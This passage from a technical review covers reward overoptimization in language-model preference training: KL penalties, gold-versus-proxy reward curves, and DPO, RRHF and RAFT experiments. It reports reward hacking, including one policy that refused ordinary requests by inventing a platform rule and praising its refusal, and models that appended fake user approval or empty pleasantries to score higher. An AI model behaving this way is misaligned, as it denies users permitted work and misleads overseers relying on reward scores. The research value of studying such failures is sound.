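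*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) instead puts calibrated uncertainty sets around reward differences. Its guarantee has a separate term for errors in those sets, and the paper proves that in the worst case this error can remain no matter how many unlabelled examples the method uses.

### From theorems to trained networks

The theorems explain why rare answers can make a KL penalty ineffective, but their numerical bounds are far too loose to predict how well any particular language model will do. If every possible setting of a network's 7 billion 16-bit weights counts as a policy, ln|Π| is about 78 billion, while UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts. The χPO theorem would then allow a shortfall larger than the whole range of the reward. PEPO's theorem requires a number of pairs that grows with the square of the number of possible answers, and there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. It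 would also require more than 7,500 separate policies, whereas Barla and colleagues found two or three enough to prevent a late decline in their experiments.

Single-policy coverage is also harder to satisfy for long answers than the small examples suggest. The coefficient applies to whole answers, so the coefficients for individual tokens multiply. If a policy has a coefficient of 1.05 at every token, regardless of the preceding tokens, its coefficient for a 200-token answer is about 17,000.

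The guarantees also apply only to a policy that exactly minimizes the loss within an allowed class, not to a network partway through training. The χPO loss alone doesn't keep a network inside that class. In Liu and colleagues' three-answer example, the clipped loss is equally low for the policy that always gives the good answer and for one that almost always gives the unseen bad answer. The assumed limit V on differences in implicit reward excludes the bad policy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing this limit may be impractical, because it would mean checking every pair of answers. In their experiments, they also had to replace z in the link function with a clipped power of z, because large probability ratios could make training unstable.

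The guarantees for DPO plus SFT, χPO and PEPO all assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be circular, no single-policy guarantee is possible. Huang and colleagues prove this with two problems in which the data cover an ideal policy well, with probability ratios of at most 2. Any algorithm, given any number of labels, falls short by at least 1/8 on one of the two, on a scale where a policy that wins every comparison beats its opponent by 1.

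The true reward in these theorems is whatever the labels reflect on average. More data reduces random error in estimating that reward but doesn't remove a bias that labellers share. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a policy that meets all these guarantees may still write answers that are too long.

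## Experiments that plot true quality against drift

The bounds from statistical theory are too loose to predict when further training starts to do harm, so researchers find that point by experiment. They train a policy to maximize a proxy reward and plot its gold reward, the stand-in for true quality, against its KL divergence from the starting model. Gold reward usually rises and then falls as the divergence grows. In the best-known of these experiments, a KL penalty affected how far the policy moved along this curve but didn't increase the gold reward at a given divergence.

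### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the experiment that most later work copies. Collecting enough human judgements to plot true quality against drift would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each pair of answers, this gold model always marked the one it scored higher as better. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which were trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

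The policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written answers. Gao and colleagues raised its proxy reward by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and switched off PPO's KL penalty in all but one set of runs. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

The curves are smooth only as averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that one small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

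### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL grows with the square of the change, so d grows roughly in proportion to it. Two formulas fit their curves, with different constants a and b for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

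The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when d reaches twice its value at the peak, or four times the KL, and reinforcement learning does so when d reaches e times its value at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL.

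The following curves use invented constants, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.16 for best-of-n and a = 0.6 and b = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 1.08 (peak) |
| 25 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.47 |
| 148 | out of reach | 0 |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Whatever the values of the constants, at twice the KL of the peak, best-of-n has lost 17% of its peak gain and reinforcement learning has lost 8%. At half the KL of the peak, best-of-n is 9% short of its peak gain and reinforcement learning is 5% short. A limit on drift therefore doesn't need to be exact to be useful, provided someone knows roughly where the peak is.

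The number of samples required also limits best-of-n in practice. In the example, it takes about 1,400 draws to reach the peak and about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. RAFT avoids this limit by repeating the selection. Its idealized fifteen rounds of best-of-8 would reach about 30 nats of drift, and true quality would end below that of the starting policy if the formula still held there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes, but the alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

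Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the curves turn down. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of gold reward on average, at any level of optimization, so the gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better within that data, but the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

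### Better proxies move the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small decrease in b changes it a lot. In the example above, lowering b from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.08 to 1.48.

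The size of the policy made much less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

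More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a scaling law for the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reaches. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2%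 of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for √M. A formula proportional to ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The data therefore establish that returns diminish steeply, but the exact formula is less certain.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The greatest possible gain from M comparisons at a KL of at most K is then

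$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit inside the minimum comes from the KL budget. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a policy with no information about the other answers can't choose well among them. With p = 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second limit from 8.7 to 13.3 nats and the greatest possible gain by only 24%.

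Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Their bound levels off instead of falling because it assumes the best possible use of the comparisons. In their construction, the proxy reward of each answer is its expected gold reward given the data, so raising the average proxy reward raises the average gold reward by the same amount. A decline in gold reward is evidence that a real reward model doesn't estimate its own uncertainty this well. Real rewards also aren't independent across answers. The experiments only reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model, so they didn't test the logarithmic rule in policy training.

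Fresh labels could help more than extra labels collected in advance. If developers train a new reward model k times along the way, and each one restarts the same curve from the beginning, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an additional gold reward of b·d·ln k. In the example, replacing the reward model once, halfway to the peak, would raise the gold reward from 1.08 to 1.82. This prediction assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances d add up across rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

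### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty weights against a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters. The gold reward depended only on the KL the policy reached, so in their setup the penalty worked like early stopping. A heavier penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, but a policy trained without a penalty had about the same gold reward when it passed through that KL.

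The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This is expected in theory, because the optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same distance. But there was no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

KL penalties may still be useful despite this finding. Developers of real models can't use a gold reward to decide when to stop, and a penalty at least keeps a long run from drifting arbitrarily far. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. They couldn't explain why PPO's limit on each update, which also slowed the drift, seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

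### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its curves have the same shape. For their scaling-law paper, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and they used each model's win rate in place of gold reward.

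For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. In runs with a small β, which allows the most drift, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then dropped as KL kept growing. The decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute it to how little the loss constrains answers outside the data. They saw similar trends with Google's Gemma 2 2B and with a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

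IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it showed little or no overoptimization. These results fit the argument for IPO's fixed margin. The smallest model did worst under every loss. It drifted much further than the larger models at the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately.

In direct methods the policy is also the reward model, so a small policy has the disadvantages of a small reward model, which were large in the reinforcement learning experiments. This may be why this result seems to conflict with the weak effect of policy size in those experiments, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two roles.

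The reinforcement learning formula also fits these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the general form of the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the use of d, and the finding that win rates rise and then fall, more than it supports a particular formula. Also, win rates can't exceed 100%, but neither formula has a fixed ceiling.

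### Length, and the failure of the loss as a guide

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether length caused the whole decline, since longer answers win comparisons more easily. They added a correction for length to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the relation between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and the correction may have made overoptimization worse. At small KL, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

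They also measured how well length alone explained the variation in the implicit reward, using summaries that the trained models wrote for new posts. Length explained more of the variation for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was tight. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features in the data. If so, a strong constraint limits how much a policy changes, but a crude feature such as length may account for a larger share of that change.

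Training statistics don't show a developer when the model's quality has peaked. For DPO and SLiC, there was little or no correlation between the win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ordered preference pairs. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within any one model size. The loss didn't predict the win rate any better. Early stopping can limit drift in direct methods, but someone has to judge the model's answers to know when to stop.

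### KL penalties in newer reinforcement learning

Several studies from 2026 can be used to check the old finding about penalties. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a stronger gold evaluator to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller language models to reproduce its scores, then used those models as judges to train policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

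One of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, scored answers without writing out any reasoning. It agreed closely with the gold evaluator on held-out answers, at 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But when Llama-3.1-8B trained against it, the judge's scores rose while the gold scores eventually fell. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and saw similar reward hacking at every weight. With larger judges that gave no reasoning, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as they had with larger proxies in 2022.

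They plotted scores against training steps, not KL, so the sweep doesn't show whether the penalty changed quality at a given KL distance. It does show that penalty weights in this range didn't prevent the decline. A much heavier weight might have prevented it, but the policy would have learned less.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a range of KL penalties while training Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries with a variant of GRPO. Heavier penalties kept the policy at lower KL but restricted its exploration. The paper's method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate KL. The paper argues that its method controls the direction in which a policy moves, whereas a KL penalty controls how far it moves.

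In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found a case where a KL penalty made a model less accurate. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, an automatic checker accepted the right answer and one specified wrong answer. In the relevant runs, the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. Raising the KL weight from 0 to 0.3 lowered the model's true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten runs.

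This happens because the best penalized policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), so right and wrong accepted answers keep their original proportions. In this experiment, about 13% of the starting model's accepted answers were wrong. Training without the penalty reduced that share because the model used the same weights for all 64 problems. An answer that the checker accepted on one problem was wrong on the other 63, and training against it there made it less likely everywhere. The penalty pulled the model back towards its original proportions of right and wrong answers.

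The direction of this effect depends on the checker's errors. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, training without a penalty could make that answer more common, and staying close to the starting model would then be safer. Li and colleagues also note that their results depend on the learning rate and come from a very small model with planted errors. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can hurt, but not how often it hurts a large language model.

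Other evidence goes against the strict early-stopping account. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) periodically replaced the reference policy with the current policy. If each stage reaches its optimum, i stages with penalty weight β multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) i times, which gives the same policy as a single stage with weight β/i against the original reference. They therefore compared these resets with a schedule that lowered the weight to β/i in stage i. The schedule did better than a fixed weight, but the resets did better than both.

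Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum thus gave different results in practice. Ackermann and colleagues think the resets keep the policy near a region that the previous stage found, where the reward model is accurate. How a KL penalty is applied can therefore matter, even if changing the weight of a fixed penalty mostly changes where training stops. However, the resets also remove the fixed anchor that limited total drift.

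### What a gold score can stand for

In the 2022 design, the gold model defines true quality. It produced the labels, so any disagreement between it and the proxy counts as the proxy's error. If gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, that is good evidence that training is exploiting the proxy. A rise in gold reward doesn't show that the answers are really improving, because it may come from errors that the two models share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want. For example, if the gold model scores long answers too highly, the measured peak may come after the point where readers would have stopped training.

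Liu, Yu and colleagues found an extreme case of this. Besides the judges that only gave a score, they trained judges to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Policies trained against these judges received very high gold scores, with no sign of a decline. The researchers saw why when they read the answers. One Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay about good habits, it replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write text.

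The gold evaluator gave this answer 9 out of 9, although it was instructed to give very low marks to answers written to trick it. Changing the instructions further didn't fix the problem. The same policy also won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the judge was GPT-4.1 and the opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash. So checking with a second OpenAI model didn't catch the problem, and a plot of gold reward would have made the run look successful.

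GPT-4's judgments of Reddit summaries are probably safer to rely on, because the direct methods never trained against GPT-4 or a model made to imitate it. These judgments still reflect one model's preferences. Such a judge can compare checkpoints cheaply and detect a decline, but people need to read some of the answers before anyone treats a high score as evidence of quality.

### Why KL is a poor common scale

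KL is a useful horizontal axis for a single method and setup, but the same KL can mean very different amounts of optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

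Changes that have nothing to do with reward can raise a policy's KL. If a policy used to choose equally between two equally good phrasings and now always uses the first, its KL rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than the KL of choosing the best of 1,400 answers, without making any answer better or worse. A small change that exploits a flaw in the reward model can do more damage with less KL.

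Results varied widely across methods on the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for their robust method. All the methods below trained the same small policy, and none had a KL penalty in its loss.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Optimizing the worst plausible reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |
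| Wang and colleagues' reward bonus | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Three of these methods peaked at about 33 nats, with gold rewards from 0.79 to 1.43. GRPO was still improving at distances where PPO had passed its peak. The evaluator was another reward model, so the exact ranking should be treated with some caution, but a single KL limit would clearly suit some of these methods better than others.

The KL budget that Aouad and colleagues derive from the number of comparisons doesn't transfer either. If the rule were K = ln(2M), PPO's peak at 27 nats would require about 270 billion comparisons. Their rule describes methods like best-of-n, which raise reward efficiently for a given KL, whereas much of PPO's KL comes from other changes. A safe distance measured for PPO or best-of-n therefore can't be used as a limit for RAFT or DPO without a new measurement.

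## Ablations in methods that sample and rank answers

Yuan and colleagues left the KL penalty out of RRHF because the method collects its answers before training begins. Their experiments mostly support that choice as long as the answers stay fixed. When they drew new answers during training, the model soon exploited the reward model, and a small KL penalty largely stopped this. RAFT draws new answers every round, but the model it trained stayed fluent without a penalty when the reward model was reasonably accurate. RAFT's main weakness is that training only on the highest-ranked answers can make a model's output less diverse.

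### Fixed and fresh answers in RRHF

Yuan and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Each prompt had six answers. The starting model generated four, and the other two came from the dataset, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected. A public reward model scored all six. The runs below start from Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the trained model's answers, so a high value often means the text isn't fluent.

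| Training answers | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none (Alpaca before RRHF) | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| fixed before training | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| fresh every 32 steps | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| fresh every 32 steps, KL coefficient 0.01 | −0.86 | 19.76 |

The reward of 0.34 is far above the −1.24 that the reward model gives the dataset's preferred answers. The replies that received it consisted almost entirely of thanks and offers of further help. A KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.01 brought perplexity back to about the level of the preferred answers (21.46), and the reward still exceeded that of every run on fixed answers. Yuan and colleagues call this result satisfactory, but they object that the penalty requires a reference model and another coefficient to tune. They tried only one coefficient in this setting, and no human raters judged the resulting model.

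Training on fixed answers limited how high the reward could go. In all ten single-round combinations of starting model and training answers in the main ablation, the trained model's average reward was within 0.08 points of the average for the best answer in each set. A model that imitates fixed answers has little opportunity to find new ways to exploit the reward model.

Training on fresh answers from the model removes the ceiling. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are empty pleasantries, and the reward model prefers them to everything else. If the model learns to copy the best of four answers exactly, about 4% of its answers will be pleasantries. If it repeats the process with new answers of its own, the share rises to 15% after the second round, 47% after the third and 92% after the fourth. The runs on fixed answers took up to 3,600 steps, and a run that long would refresh its answers more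 than 110 times if it did so every 32 steps. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, found that the share of a model's medical notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% under DPO, even after they had corrected the judge using typical notes.

The case for omitting the penalty depends on how much reward the fixed answers receive. The amount of drift in these runs is unknown because Yuan and colleagues didn't measure KL. They also never combined fixed answers with a penalty.

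### Fixed answers can still do damage

The same method worked poorly with LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning. Training on fixed answers from diverse beam search raised its perplexity from 20.78 to 67.12. Diverse beam search looks for several probable answers while discouraging overlap between them. With answers from ordinary beam search, perplexity fell to 17.03, and with only the dataset's two answers it fell to 18.49.

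The diverse answers are a more likely cause of the large change in LLaMA's perplexity than its lack of instruction tuning, which Yuan and colleagues suggest. Lack of instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the same model did well with ordinary beam search. The best answers had almost the same average reward with diverse beam search (−1.27) as with ordinary beam search (−1.26), so the reward scores didn't reveal the problem. Since the high perplexity didn't come with a higher reward, this looks more like imitation of bad text than overoptimization.

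Perplexity is also a crude measure. The dataset's rejected answers average 121, so a value of 67 could come from ordinary, if clumsy, dialogue. A model can also collapse without any rise in perplexity, as happened when Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward.

| Training answers | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none (before RRHF) | 0.539 | 35.47 |
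| fixed before training | 0.861 | 32.08 |
| fresh every 128 steps | 0.990 | 32.08 |
| fresh every 128 steps, KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.635 | 32.09 |

With fresh answers and no penalty, the model learned to write "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" whatever the review had said so far. One completion called the skateboarder Tony Alva a great film. The sentence is fluent, so GPT-2 gave it a high probability. Perplexity was almost identical in all the RRHF runs, which suggests that it is a poor measure of drift on this task. Training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 produced a lower reward than training on fixed answers. Yuan and colleagues printed examples only from the collapsed model, so it is unclear how varied the fixed-answer model's reviews were.

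### Repeated rounds and invented praise

Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling answers in rounds, a compromise between using one fixed set and constantly refreshing it. After each run of three epochs, the trained Alpaca model generated a new set of answers, and training continued on those.

| Round | Reward of the trained model | Average best reward in its training set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
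| 1 | −1.02 | −0.95 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.96 | −0.77 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.94 | −0.65 | 0.29 |

The first column suggests slow, safe progress, and perplexity stayed below 15 throughout. But Yuan and colleagues cut off every test answer at the end of the model's first turn before scoring it, because models often kept writing. A model would ask whether its response was harmless and helpful, then write a reply in which the user agreed that it was. The reward model gave such text high scores.

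The training answers kept these additions. Yuan and colleagues say that uncut test answers would again have scored close to the best training answers. The gap in the table, which quadrupled in two rounds, is therefore a rough measure of how much reward came from text after the first turn.

Cutting the answers is reasonable for judging what a user would see, because a chat system can also stop the model at the end of its turn. When human raters compared 100 pairs, they preferred the second-round model in ten, never preferred the first-round model, and called the rest ties. But the cut hides the exploitation while training continues to reward it, so a developer who looked only at the shortened answers would see a small improvement.

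### What the RRHF loss does

RRHF's ranking loss also limits how far it moves the policy, because it has no margin and its gradient becomes zero as soon as a pair is in the right order. Suppose two answers have 100 tokens each, and the better one's average log-probability per token is higher by 0.001. Its total log-probability is then 0.1 higher, so it is about 1.1 times as probable as the worse one, and the ranking loss already has zero gradient. With a required margin of 0.1 per token, the gradient would stay nonzero until the better answer was about 22,000 times as probable. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

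This limit applies only to pairs that the policy has already learned to order. After training, the policy's scores agreed with human preferences on 62% of test pairs, up from 45% before training, while the reward model agreed on 68%. New answers therefore still include misordered pairs, and the ranking loss becomes nonzero again on those pairs. The supervised term on the best answer stays active even when the order is right.

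Yuan and colleagues removed the ranking loss from RRHF in one experiment with Alpaca and ordinary beam search. The reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, and perplexity rose slightly, from 14.37 to 14.74. Alpaca started with a reward of −1.18, so imitating the best answer alone gained only 0.04 points, and the ranking loss added another 0.11. In preliminary tests, multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 gave worse results. This hints that the supervised term is useful, because a heavier ranking loss reduces that term's relative weight. But they never removed the supervised term alone, so its effect on drift in RRHF is untested.

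### The KL penalty in RAFT

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on the same kind of dialogue, starting from LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning. They sampled eight answers per prompt and varied the KL coefficient in the ranking score. Their perplexity measures how well the trained model itself predicts the dataset's preferred answers, unlike the perplexity used for RRHF.

| Method | KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity |
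|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| RAFT | 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT | 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 |
| RAFT | 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 |
| RAFT | 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |

A heavier penalty kept RAFT closer to its starting model but did not improve perplexity. With PPO, doubling the coefficient lowered perplexity from 4.469 to 4.156. Even the largest coefficient reduced RAFT's gain in reward by only 8%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the penalty in RAFT mainly trades reward against distance from the starting model, and that developers can decide whether they need it.

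A policy can change substantially while its perplexity stays nearly constant. The rise from 3.781 to 3.921 is about 0.036 nats per token, which makes a typical preferred answer of 100 tokens about 38 times less probable. Like the forward KL, perplexity on the dataset's answers also gives little weight to new kinds of answers that the trained policy has started to produce.

The comparison with PPO has other weaknesses. To save memory, PPO trained only a small set of added weights, while RAFT trained the whole model. PPO also adjusted its KL coefficient during training. Most importantly, the rewards in the table come from the same reward model the methods trained against, so they can't reveal overoptimization.

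On 100 prompts, human raters compared both PPO models with a version of RAFT that drew 32 answers per prompt. They preferred RAFT to PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 by 66 to 14, and to PPO with a coefficient of 0.05 by 44 to 32; the rest were ties. GPT-4 also favoured RAFT in both comparisons. These results make it unlikely that RAFT's high reward came mostly from exploiting the reward model, but no rater compared RAFT models with different KL coefficients.

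### When RAFT's reward model is wrong

An earlier reward model wrongly gave higher scores to answers containing emoji or the # sign, and the model trained with RAFT quickly began to insert them at random places in its answers. Dong and colleagues noticed the problem because the selected answers became less diverse. They fixed it by cleaning or deleting the affected answers before each round of fine-tuning. This is easy with RAFT because the data selection is finished before the model is updated.

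Such filters may preserve only the property they measure. *No Model Required* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning mainly made models repeat phrases, and that a filter based on the entropy of the text slowed this down. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell equally under all three filtering conditions.

To study overoptimization, Dong and colleagues treated their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, then ran RAFT and PPO against two weaker proxies. Under both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. With the 124-million-parameter proxy, RAFT's gold reward peaked much higher than PPO's but then fell sharply. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy, the decline was much smaller.

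The gold reward typically began to fall when the proxy reward's growth slowed or stopped. RAFT's standard rule is to continue training until the proxy reward stops rising, and Dong and colleagues waited for three rounds without an increase. Stopping then is probably too late if the reward model is weak.

When RRHF gets fresh answers every 32 steps, it is nearly the same procedure as RAFT, because it works through 2,048 prompts between refreshes, the size of one RAFT round. Yet RRHF collapsed without a penalty, while RAFT stayed fluent. Three differences might explain this. RAFT's reward model was more accurate, agreeing with human labels on about 75% of held-out pairs, compared with 68% for RRHF's. RAFT also usually stopped after 10 to 18 rounds, and RRHF had a ranking loss that pushed some answers down. No experiment separates these explanations, but the emoji episode and the weak proxies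 suggest that the reward model mattered a lot.

### Why picking a winner weakens the penalty

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared RAFT with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a simple policy-gradient method. RLOO draws k answers to a prompt and gives each one a weight,

$$w_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j $$

where R_i is the answer's reward after the KL penalty, as in RAFT's optional ranking score. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers that of answers with negative ones, in proportion to the weight. RAFT uses the same penalized rewards only to pick a winner.

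Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues, with two answers per prompt. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, RAFT and RLOO reached the same KL from the reference policy, but RLOO had a higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference policy. They attribute this to RAFT's dependence on one top-ranked answer. A large penalty can change which answer ranks first, and RAFT then discards the rest of the sample.

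A further reason follows from the formula for the best KL-regularized policy. At that optimum, every answer to a prompt has the same penalized reward, β ln Z(x), because the larger log-ratio penalty on a better answer exactly cancels its extra reward. RLOO's weights are then all zero, so the policy does not change. RAFT still chooses one of the tied answers and gives it the same weight in training as a clear winner, so its updates can move the policy even when there is no more penalized reward to gain.

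More samples seem to help RAFT. GPT-4 judged the answers, and RLOO's win rate averaged over three combinations of model and dataset was 5.2 points higher than RAFT's with two answers per prompt and 2.4 points higher with four. The KL experiment used only two answers per prompt, so it is probably a hard case for RAFT. With four answers, RAFT beat both PPO and DPO in all three combinations, although the PPO model on Llama had learned to write replies only about 16 tokens long.

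Reward noise exposes the same weakness. If one of two answers is truly better by one point and each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, RAFT picks the better answer 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, it does so only 56% of the time, so it trains on a nearly random choice. Noise also makes individual RLOO updates less reliable, but it doesn't change the expected update because the errors cancel on average. When Ahmadian and colleagues added noise with standard deviations of 3 and 5, RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's.

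Dong and colleagues had found RAFT robust to noise, but their test was easier. They added noise with a standard deviation of about 1, drew 32 answers per prompt and compared RAFT with PPO. Some of the noise shifted the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, which can't change their ranking. Random noise is a milder problem than a consistent error. If the reward model always overrates empty pleasantries, RLOO will also learn to produce them. Ahmadian and colleagues left overoptimization to future work.

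### Loss of diversity in reasoning tasks

When mathematics problems have known answers, a program can check the final result, which removes most of the reward error. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used such problems to compare RAFT with reinforcement learning. Each method drew four answers per prompt, and RAFT trained only on the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

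| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO to RAFT. It reweights the kept answers to account for changes in the policy since it drew them, and it clips the updates. Once a token in a kept answer has become more than 20% more probable than when the policy drew it, clipping removes the gradient that would raise it further. Reweighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so limiting each update mattered here. Ahmadian and colleagues had turned off PPO's clipping without harm and found that it affected less than 5% of the loss. Xiong and colleagues suggest that even rare clipping can prevent a few very large, damaging updates.

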